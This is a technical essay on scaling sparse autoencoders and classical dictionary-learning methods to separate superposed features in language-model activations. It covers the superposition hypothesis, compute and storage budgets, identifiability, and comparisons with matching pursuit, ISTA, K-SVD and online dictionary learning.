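# Scalable methods for disentangling features in the activations of large neural networks

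## What is being disentangled, and why is it tangled?

A large neural network turns each piece of its input into long lists of numbers. Its developers choose the training procedure, but what the numbers mean is determined during training and isn't recorded anywhere. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. A single list appears to carry many concepts at once, added together, so a researcher who wants to study one concept must first separate it from the rest. Disentangling methods attempt to do this automatically, without being given the concepts in advance.

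The idea that networks may spread a concept over many units is older than deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to papers that Geoffrey Hinton and others published in 1986.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation. In large models, d is in the thousands. The network under study is called the subject model.

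Researchers usually read activations from either the multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons or the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Each neuron in the MLP block takes a weighted sum of the block's inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the outputs of all the neurons together form the activation. The residual stream is a running total that links the layers. Each block computes its output from the current total and adds it back, so after layer 10 the residual stream contains the token's initial embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 10 have added.

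We have some reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates in a neuron layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call these coordinates a privileged basis. Word embeddings lack one, because multiplying them all by an invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse changes the embeddings but not the model's outputs. Much the same is true of the residual stream, so a single coordinate of it need not mean anything.

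Interpreting neurons one at a time was the natural way to begin, but it proved difficult because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found a neuron that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

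### Concepts as directions

A concept that does not correspond to a single neuron may still correspond to a combination of neurons, which is a direction in the d-dimensional space. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. A feature is a property that the subject model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". If features 1, 2 and 3 have directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ and strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the activation is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃.

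*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that a model combines concepts by adding their vectors and that the length of each vector gives the intensity of its concept. The hypothesis concerns only how the model stores the result of a computation. The computation itself, such as deciding whether a text is in French, may be very nonlinear. The weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are stored this way, has good support, since simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations and adding a direction to an activation can steer a model's output. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, that all concepts are stored this way, fails for some models.

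Some features are multi-dimensional, meaning that they occupy a plane or a larger subspace and do not split into separate features with one direction each. The standard example is the days of the week, which a model can place in order around a circle, with each day a seventh of a turn from the next. Identifying the day takes two coordinates, and neither means much without the other. A method that returns single directions can at best represent the circle as several separate directions, and its output will not show that they form a circle. No one knows how common multi-dimensional features are.

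### Three features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, the right rotation would separate them. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the inner product of any two is −½. Each vector is the direction of one feature, whose strength is zero or positive. To read back a feature's strength, we take the inner product of the activation with its direction and apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three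 inner products are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the last two to zero. Three features in two dimensions can therefore be recovered exactly when only one is active, but not when they occur together.

| True strengths | Activation | Strengths read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | w₁ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | w₁ + w₂ | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, ½, 0 | w₁ + ½w₂ | ¾, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | w₁ | 1, 0, 0 |

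When two features are active, the simple readout gets their strengths wrong and can miss the weaker one altogether. But anyone who knows that at most two features are active can still solve for both strengths, because a point such as w₁ + ½w₂ lies in the wedge between w₁ and w₂. When all three are active, no decoder can recover the strengths, because the three vectors sum to zero. Strengths of 2, 1, 1 therefore produce exactly the same activation as 1, 0, 0.

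This overlap matters less when the features are rare, because they are then seldom active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, and all three on one in a million.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such arrangements. They built synthetic data with 20 features of declining importance and trained small networks to compress them into five dimensions and reconstruct them. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when features were always active. As the features became rarer, it kept more than five, at first by storing pairs in opposite directions. A larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions produced triangles like the one above, along with pentagons and tetrahedra.

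A high-dimensional space has room for far more features than a plane. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features that can be both stored and read back linearly may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But according to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that must work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once.

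### Why PCA and ICA stop at d

Principal component analysis (PCA) was an early tool for looking inside networks; Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small recurrent network in 1991. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activations' d-by-d covariance matrix, so there are at most d of them.

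In the triangle example, PCA can return only two directions for the three features, and those two may not correspond to any feature. If the features are independent and equally variable, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more of the data's statistics than PCA does. It looks for directions along which the readings are statistically independent, so it can often find the right axes where PCA leaves the rotation undetermined. But standard ICA learns a square d-by-d matrix to unmix the activation, so it produces only d outputs. Given three features in a plane, it would still produce two.

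The choice of method therefore depends on whether the subject model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, d. If it represents d features or fewer, along independent directions, some invertible linear map separates them and the classical tools might work. If it represents more than d, no such map exists, and only a method that can return more than d directions can list them all.

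### The dictionary model and the basic sparse autoencoder

Sparse dictionary learning drops both the right angles and the limit of d. It describes each activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with only a few of the zᵢ different from zero.

Here b is a fixed offset, d₁ to dₙ are directions of length 1 in the same space as x, and zᵢ is the strength of direction i on this token. The n directions make up the dictionary. A latent is one of these directions together with its strength on every input. The term is separate from "feature" because a latent is something a method returns, and it may not match anything the subject model represents.

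Usually n is much larger than d, so there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sets of strengths can reproduce the same x. In the triangle, (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all give w₁. To select among them, we require sparsity, meaning that few strengths are non-zero. This requirement is based on a guess that any one token involves only a handful of the many things a model can represent. The guess is plausible for language, since a recipe in French has little to do with DNA sequences or tax law.

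A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that learns the dictionary together with a quick way of computing the strengths. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Dz

The encoder matrix E has n rows, one for each latent, and each row measures how well the activation matches a pattern. The numbers in c shift those measurements. A negative entry works as a threshold, so that weak interference from other features does not switch the latent on. ReLU then sets everything below zero to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix D are the directions d₁ to dₙ, and the output x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c on a large store of recorded activations, with no labels, to minimise

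‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|).

The squared error term trains the latents to reconstruct the activation. The remaining term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The L1 penalty does have a slope, which pushes every active strength towards zero at a constant rate. In the triangle, the strengths (2, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) reconstruct w₁ equally well, but their penalties are 4λ and λ, so the sparser set has the lower loss. The constant λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise doubling every direction and halving every strength would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

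The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature. Suppose a single latent has exactly the right direction and the true strength is t. Minimising (t − z)² + λz gives z = t − λ/2. Later designs avoid this with other activation functions, such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths.

The approach became prominent in 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail and argued that the typical latent, unlike the typical neuron, was interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues independently reported on the same approach that year.

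### A disputed hypothesis

Whether features outnumber dimensions in trained language models is an open question. Elhage and colleagues showed with toy models that superposition can arise when the data is built to have rare features, but they called it very unclear how far the results generalise.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they appear to be. If two neurons store two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions don't overlap. Training can also favour polysemantic neurons because they can lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss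 falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. They also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

Another argument relies on the success of SAEs. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of latents that Anthropic extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet as direct evidence of superposition, since the model has far fewer dimensions than that. This seems hasty, because researchers choose the number of latents before training, and an SAE with millions of them can return millions of directions however many features the model has. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports that extraction, makes the weaker claim that toy models show that superposition occurs in at least some situations. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

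In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire rejected the hypothesis, which he had helped to propose. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reproduces passages in which Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known examples and that most neurons are already readable. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. The example suggests that inputs that seem unrelated can share a feature the observer has not noticed.

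His argument is about neurons, though, and the residual stream would still carry many concepts even if individual neurons were readable. GPT-2 XL, one of the models he examined, has 307,200 neurons, all of which write into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. If even one neuron in a hundred carried its own concept, the stream would receive more concept directions than it has dimensions. This count does not establish whether later layers can recover each concept separately, which Shi and colleagues require in their definition of superposition.

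## What must a method be able to do at this scale?

A method that returns more than d directions might be able to list features in superposition. On a large model, it must also process billions of activations, and researchers need some reason to believe the result. The table lists ten requirements that follow from the size and nature of the data. T is the number of training tokens.

| Computational | Statistical |
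|---|---|
| Train on a stream of activations in about one pass | Reach a solution that the data determine, even when n exceeds d |
| Use an amount of memory that does not grow with T | See enough examples of rare features |
| Keep the cost per activation at most linear in n and in d | Return much the same latents on a second run |
| Split the work over many processors | Tolerate correlated and heavy-tailed data |
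| Encode new tokens cheaply | Allow checks without a list of the true features |

### A worked budget

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 residual-stream activations from 40 billion tokens. An illustrative budget can use the same number of latents (n = 2²⁴, about 16.8 million) and tokens (T = 40 billion), with an activation width of d = 4,096. That width comes from much smaller models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so the results are not an estimate of the resources OpenAI used.

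| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from one layer, at 16 bits per number | T × d × 2 bytes | about 330 TB |
| Parameters in the encoder and decoder | 2 × n × d | about 137 billion |
| One dense n-by-d multiplication | 2 × n × d operations per token | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| The same multiplication over the whole run | 2 × n × d × T operations | about 5.5 × 10²¹ |

A dense multiplication uses every entry of the matrix, including the rows for latents that turn out to be inactive. The factor of 2 in the operation count comes from one multiplication and one addition per entry.

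A language model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, by the usual rule of thumb. Encoding one activation in this budget therefore takes about as much computation as running a 70-billion-parameter model on one token, although the subject model might have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training takes about five matrix multiplications of this size per token, two to encode and decode and three to compute the gradients, unless the software skips inactive latents.

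*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,000 latents. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The dictionary in our budget is 128 times as wide and needs five times as many tokens, so the same chips would take nearly two years.

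### Training on a stream

A method has to process 330 TB of activations in batches, and each extra pass means reading all of them again. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep a single SAE supplied. At 1 GiB per second, one pass over 330 TB takes three and a half days, and fifty passes take about half a year.

Between batches, the method can keep the dictionary and any statistics whose size doesn't grow with the number of tokens. A d-by-d covariance matrix, for example, takes 67 MB at 32 bits. Storing data for every token is much harder. The strengths of all n latents on all 40 billion tokens would take up 1.3 exabytes at 16 bits, about 4,000 times as much as the activations. Even storing only the active latents, at 100 per token, would take about 20 TB.

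The limit on resources per activation rules out most steps that compare latents with one another. A table of the inner products between all pairs of latent directions would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up 560 TB at 16 bits per entry, more than the activations themselves.

The dictionary is also too large for one processor. Its parameters take 550 GB at 32 bits each, and Adam, a common training algorithm, normally keeps two running averages per parameter. Together these take about 1.6 TB, which requires at least 21 processors with 80 GB of memory each. A ReLU SAE is easy to split across processors because each one can hold a slice of the dictionary, compute the strengths of its own latents and pass on only its share of the reconstruction, which is d numbers per token. A method that must update its latents one after another gains much less from extra processors.

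A dictionary still requires computation after training, because researchers have to run it over new text to learn what its latents respond to. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a pipeline that does this on 100 million tokens for millions of latents. For each latent, the pipeline keeps the tokens that activate it most strongly and a random sample of the others that activate it. Anyone who wants to monitor a model in use must also encode tokens as the model processes them. An SAE has an amortised encoder, which computes the latents' strengths in one learned pass. A method that instead solves an optimisation problem for each token, with 100 steps that each take one dense multiplication, needs 100 times as much computation.

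### Storing activations or generating them again

A team can run the subject model once and save the activations, or it can keep only the text and run the subject model during training. Text takes far less space, at two to four bytes per token compared with 8,192 bytes per activation, so 40 billion tokens of text take 80 to 160 GB.

Lieberum and colleagues saved their activations for Gemma Scope, about 20 PiB in total. For one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations took about 100 TiB at 32 bits. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. The lower cost matters because they trained several SAEs with different levels of sparsity on the same activations and wanted to be able to retrain any of them. Those training jobs could also share disk reads through a common server. For the successor, Gemma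 Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes.

*Llama Scope* (He et al., 2024) instead generated activations while training its 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. It held them in a buffer, refilling half at a time and then reshuffling the whole buffer. This avoids storing a large set of activations, but anyone who later wants to train another SAE has to run the subject model again. Lieberum and colleagues agree that this approach is better when disk space is limited, when disks are slow, or when a team knows in advance exactly which settings it will use.

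Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that generating Mistral-7B activations for 1 million tokens took about 25 times as long as the dictionary's forward and backward passes on them. The figure is an average over 20 runs, and their experiments used a single A100 GPU. Their dictionary is made of small subspaces instead of single directions. The main version for Mistral-7B has 4,096 groups of eight directions, or 32,768 directions in all.

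The ratio depends heavily on this setup. Dalili and Mahdavi ran all 32 layers of Mistral-7B but needed only the activations at layer 8. Stopping there would have saved roughly three quarters of the work. Their dictionary is also small by the standards of our budget. A dictionary with 2²⁴ directions is 512 times as wide, and if its passes took 512 times as long, they would take about 20 times as long as generating the activations. I therefore expect generation to take most of the time for narrow dictionaries and the dictionary's own passes to take most of it for very wide ones, at least without software that exploits sparsity.

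Larger subject models shift the balance back towards generating activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Each machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in six hours, or process 40 billion tokens in a little over three days. Goodfire reached this speed partly by using existing text, since a model can process many tokens of it in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

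### Why activations are shuffled

A language model produces activations in the order of the text, so neighbouring activations often concern the same subject. A batch of 4,096 consecutive activations might come from just a few documents. Its updates would favour latents for the subjects of those documents, and the next batch would shift the dictionary towards other subjects. Anthropic says shuffling is meant to prevent the SAE from learning spurious patterns that depend on order.

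Shuffling becomes awkward when the data no longer fit in memory. Anthropic's researchers at first split the output among several jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote its own part of the shuffled order. By the time they were working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the data had grown to 100 TB and a shuffle took days.

They replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. Each job reads a different part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the next hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but it is 100 times smaller than the original dataset. With 100 GB of memory per job, two passes can handle 10 TB and three can handle a petabyte. The 330 TB in our budget would need three passes.

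A less thorough shuffle may be enough. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Gemma Scope 2*. If each text supplies about 1,000 tokens, a bucket mixes about 1,000 texts, and a batch of 4,096 contains about four tokens from each. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but they did not test this systematically.

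### When the data leave a choice

In the triangle example, we knew the directions and only had to find the strengths. In a real model, a method has to find both from the activations alone. A solution is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data and the stated assumptions, ignoring the order of the latents.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is possible in two steps. First, identifiability theory gives conditions under which a network trained to classify inputs represents the underlying variables linearly. Second, compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which the sparse strengths are unique. The first step assumes, among other things, that training has reached a global optimum, which is hard to verify for a language model.

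Some ambiguities remain however much data there is. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, a method can recover only their combined direction from the activations. When the data leave the choice of latents open, the training objective can determine it. For example, if a two-dimensional feature's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular latents can reconstruct every point, provided negative strengths are allowed. A point halfway between them has strength 1/√2 on each, so its L1 penalty is √2 λ. Adding a third latent that points at it lowers that penalty to λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that extra directions of this kind lower the L1-penalised loss even when the existing ones already span the feature. Their result does not cover TopK, but it shows that the number of latents can depend on the penalty as well as the subject model.

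### Rare features and repeated runs

A feature that is active on one token in a million occurs about 40,000 times in 40 billion tokens. One that is active on one token in a billion occurs only about 40 times in the same number of tokens, and about eight times in a run of 8 billion. The method has to find the rare feature's direction from those few examples, and other features are probably active in each of them.

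A wide dictionary also gives each latent less training signal. With 100 active latents per token, a batch of 4,096 tokens produces about 410,000 activations across 16.8 million latents. The average latent is therefore active about once every 41 batches, and many are active much less often. McDougall and colleagues found that most latents in their SAEs were rarely active, with a long tail of frequencies. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of training tokens cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of latents, because the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

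Training also starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. If a latent appears in only one run, a researcher can't tell whether it reflects the subject model or the starting values. If the model represents more features than the dictionary has latents, the runs may disagree only because each found a different subset of real features. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are real features either, since every run might divide up the circle in the same way. McDougall and colleagues released some of their dictionaries in versions trained from different random seeds, so others can compare them.

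### Correlated and heavy-tailed data

Features in real text are correlated. If two perpendicular features usually occur together at equal strength, one latent for their combined direction has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents, by the same arithmetic as for the circle. To handle this correlation, a method has to learn the separate features from the less common tokens on which only one is active.

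The typical length of activations also varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so Lieberum and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues both divide the activations at each site by a fixed number to make their mean squared length 1. They can then reuse training settings across layers, but tokens at the same site still differ in length. Suppose one token in 1,024 has an activation 100 times as long as the others. That token accounts for about 91% of the total squared length, and because the loss squares the error, the SAE could reduce its loss most by reconstructing that token well.

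Developers usually leave such tokens out. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope suites all exclude start, end and padding tokens. Qwen Scope, a suite for the Qwen models, filters out activations with large norms, but its developers do not specify the exact threshold. These exclusions make training easier, but the dictionary is then never fitted to part of what the subject model computes.

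### Checking without ground truth

No one has a list of the features in a large language model to check a dictionary against. Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but a low error doesn't show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each possible one, but we would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

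Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as whether the subject model still predicts text well when reconstructions replace its original activations, or whether a short description predicts when a latent is active. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, and McDougall and colleagues repeated this in 2025. Tests on synthetic data avoid the problem because the experimenter knows the features, but they are informative only to the extent that the data are realistic.

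The tests must also be fast. At one minute per latent, a person would need about 32 years of nonstop work to look at 16.8 million of them. To evaluate six SAEs, He and colleagues sampled 128 latents from each and had GPT-4o describe and score them. They also inspected some by hand and found that about 10% were not interpretable. A sample of this size can estimate the share of interpretable latents to within several percentage points, but it can't show whether a particular latent outside the sample is interpretable. Because they looked only at the contexts in which each latent was most active, a latent could receive a high score even if its weaker activity followed no clear pattern.

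## Why are sparse autoencoders used instead of classical dictionary learning?

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse dictionary learning in the 1990s to model how the visual cortex might represent natural images, and engineers later applied it to medical scans and image restoration. By 2010 they had several well-understood algorithms for it. Some of these can find more accurate codes than an SAE's encoder can, but the computation they require grows too quickly for a dictionary with millions of latents and a dataset with billions of activations.

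### Two problems solved in turn

A dictionary learner has two unknowns, the dictionary D and the strengths z of the latents on each activation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) describes finding them as two nested problems. The inner problem, sparse coding, is to find the strengths for a fixed dictionary, and the outer problem is to improve the dictionary for fixed strengths. Classical algorithms alternate between the two until they converge.

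The outer problem is ordinary least squares, but the inner one is much harder. Solving it exactly means finding the k latents, out of n, whose weighted sum comes closest to the activation x. If we knew which k to use, least squares would give their weights, but with 16.8 million latents and k = 100 there are about 10⁵⁶⁴ sets to choose from.

Exact sparse coding is NP-hard, so no one knows a fast algorithm that works in every case. Such an algorithm would solve a large class of problems for which no one has found a fast algorithm despite decades of work. One of them is exact cover, which asks, given 3m objects and a list of groups of three, whether some of the groups together contain every object exactly once. We can write each group as a vector with a 1 for each of its three objects and a 0 for every other object, and let x be the vector of all ones. Any m groups contain at most 3m different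 objects, so a weighted sum of m group vectors can equal x only if no two of the groups overlap. An exact cover therefore exists exactly when the sparsest code for x uses m groups, so an algorithm that always finds the sparsest code also solves exact cover.

This applies to the worst case, but simple approximate algorithms provably find the right code when the directions in a dictionary overlap little and few latents are active.

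### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, builds a code one latent at a time. It keeps a residual, which is the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain. At the start this is the whole activation. Each step then has three parts:

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every direction in the dictionary.
2. Choose the latent with the largest inner product and add that number to its strength.
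3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.

Suppose the dictionary has two directions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1.4, 0.3), which is the first direction at strength 1 plus the second at strength 0.5. The inner products are 1.4 and 1.3, so matching pursuit chooses the first latent at strength 1.4. The residual is now (0, 0.3), and the next step adds the second latent at strength 0.18. Matching pursuit has chosen the right latents but given them the wrong strengths, because the first step assigned the overlap between the two directions entirely to the first latent. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant from the same year, recomputes the strengths of all the chosen latents by least squares after every step, so here it would return exactly 1 and 0.5.

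Matching pursuit needs little memory beyond the dictionary, since the residual has only d numbers, and its compute per activation is linear in n and in d. But every step includes a dense n-by-d multiplication. With the budget from the previous section (n = 16.8 million, d = 4,096) and k = 100, encoding one activation takes 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, about as many as a language model with 7 trillion parameters needs for one token. Matching pursuit therefore does not meet the requirement that encoding take little compute.

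For smaller dictionaries, storing a table of the overlaps between all pairs of latents reduces each step after the first to about 2n operations. This works because subtracting one latent from the residual changes every other latent's inner product with the residual in proportion to the overlap between the two directions. For 16.8 million latents, this is the 560 TB table described earlier, which is too large to store.

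### Iterative soft thresholding

Another way round the hard search is to replace the limit of k active latents with the L1 penalty. For a fixed dictionary, the problem of minimising ‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ) over non-negative strengths is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Iterative soft thresholding starts with every strength at zero and repeats

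z ← ReLU(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L − λ/(2L)).

The term Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains the inner product of the residual with each direction, so the strengths of all latents that match the residual increase at the same time. Subtracting λ/(2L) then lowers every strength equally, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, and dividing by it keeps the steps from overshooting.

This example uses the same two directions, with L = 1.8, λ = 0.2 and the input (0.8, 0.6), which equals the second direction. The first step gives strengths of about 0.39 and 0.50, so both latents are active. The algorithm then gradually moves strength from the first latent to the second, and it takes 19 steps to switch the first one off. The strengths settle at 0 and 0.9, rather than 0 and 1, because the L1 penalty always causes shrinkage.

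Each step takes about one dense multiplication, so 100 steps take about as much computation as matching pursuit with k = 100. Costa and colleagues note that such solvers typically converge sublinearly. For example, if the error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many steps.

Very wide dictionaries make this worse. The eigenvalues of DᵀD sum to n and at most d are non-zero, so the largest, L, is at least n/d, or 4,096 in our budget. A step size that is safe for every input then changes each latent's strength by at most 1/4,096 of the inner product between its dictionary direction and the residual. Software can try larger steps when few latents are active, but the number of steps needed is hard to know in advance, unlike in matching pursuit, where it is k.

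### K-SVD and online dictionary learning

Both algorithms so far solve only the inner problem. K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, adds a dictionary update:

1. Encode every activation in the dataset, usually with orthogonal matching pursuit.
2. Take one latent and find all the tokens on which it is active.
3. For those tokens, compute the reconstruction error that would remain without this latent.
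4. Replace the latent's direction and its strengths on those tokens with the pair that best fits these errors. The singular value decomposition of the error matrix gives this pair, hence the algorithm's name.
5. Move on to the next latent. After the last one, start again with step 1.

If each activation could use only one latent, with its strength fixed at 1, this would reduce to k-means clustering.

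K-SVD works well on small image patches, but it fails several of the requirements. It has to store both the activations and their codes, about 350 TB in our budget, and pass over them many times. With 100 active latents per token, the average latent is active on about 240,000 of the 40 billion tokens, and the error matrix used to update it takes about 2 GB at 16 bits. The updates run one after another because each uses the results of the previous ones. Even at one second per latent, one round over 16.8 million latents would take more than six months. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls K-SVD and similar algorithms "often prohibitively expensive" for language model activations.

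Julien Mairal and colleagues removed the need to store the dataset in 2009. Their online dictionary learning uses the fact that, for fixed codes, the total squared error depends on the dictionary only through two running sums:

A = Σ zzᵀ, an n-by-n table of how strongly each pair of latents is active together

B = Σ xzᵀ, a d-by-n table of the activations on which each latent is active, weighted by its strength

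For each new activation or small batch, the algorithm solves the L1-penalised coding problem, adds the results to A and B, and then improves the directions one at a time. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th columns of A and B, and Aᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of A, the update is

dᵢ ← dᵢ + (bᵢ − Daᵢ)/Aᵢᵢ,

after which it rescales any direction longer than 1. The algorithm can then discard the activation. The sums still contain codes from earlier, worse dictionaries, but these matter less and less as the dictionary settles.

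Online dictionary learning therefore trains on a stream, and its memory use grows with the square of n but not with T. For 16,000 latents, A takes about 1 GB at 32 bits, which is manageable. For 16.8 million, it could take 560 TB even at 16 bits. A starts out mostly empty, but each token with 100 active latents can add 10,000 entries, so 40 billion tokens can make more additions than A has entries. If A filled up, one update of the whole dictionary would take about 4,000 times as many operations as encoding a batch of 4,096 activations with an SAE.

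Gradient descent avoids this table. The gradient of the squared error with respect to direction dᵢ is −2zᵢ(x − Dz), which is zero whenever latent i is inactive, so each token changes only k directions. Gradient descent solves the outer problem at scale, and SAEs use it to learn their decoders. The remaining problem is the compute needed for sparse coding, which every classical method must repeat for each activation.

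### An encoder that stops after one step

When iterative soft thresholding starts from z = 0, the residual is the whole activation and the first step simplifies to

z = ReLU(Dᵀx/L − λ/(2L)).

The encoder of an SAE is ReLU(E(x − b) + c). Apart from the offset b, this is the same as the first thresholding step if E is Dᵀ/L and every entry of c is −λ/(2L). An SAE takes only this one step, but training can adjust E and give each latent its own threshold, so that the result is as close as possible to what repeated steps would eventually reach.

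In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced learned ISTA (LISTA), which turns a fixed number of thresholding steps into the layers of a neural network and trains the weights. An SAE encoder is the same kind of network with only one layer. Later work showed that LISTA networks can converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each layer.

In our budget, the SAE encodes an activation with one dense multiplication, while matching pursuit needs 100. The saving is smaller in training, where a complete SAE step takes about five dense multiplications per token, so training with matching pursuit would take at least 20 times as much compute. However, the SAE has to store a second n-by-d matrix, which takes another 275 GB at 32 bits.

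| Method | Dense multiplications to encode one activation | Memory beyond the dictionary | Main obstacle with 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | k | One residual | Cost of encoding |
| Iterative soft thresholding | One per step, often 100 or more | Strengths for the current batch | Cost of encoding |
| K-SVD | k, repeated in every round | All activations and codes | Stored data, many passes, updates in sequence |
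| Online dictionary learning | About k | An n-by-n table | Memory |
| SAE | 1 | Encoder matrix | Errors in the codes |

### What the single step gets wrong

Suppose again that the two directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and that the input is (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that uses the directions themselves as its weights gives the latents scores of 0.8 and 1.0 and activates both. The reconstruction is (1.6, 0.6), whose first coordinate is twice as large as it should be. Matching pursuit computes the same two scores but selects only the second latent, which has the higher score. Subtracting its contribution leaves a remainder of zero, so the algorithm stops.

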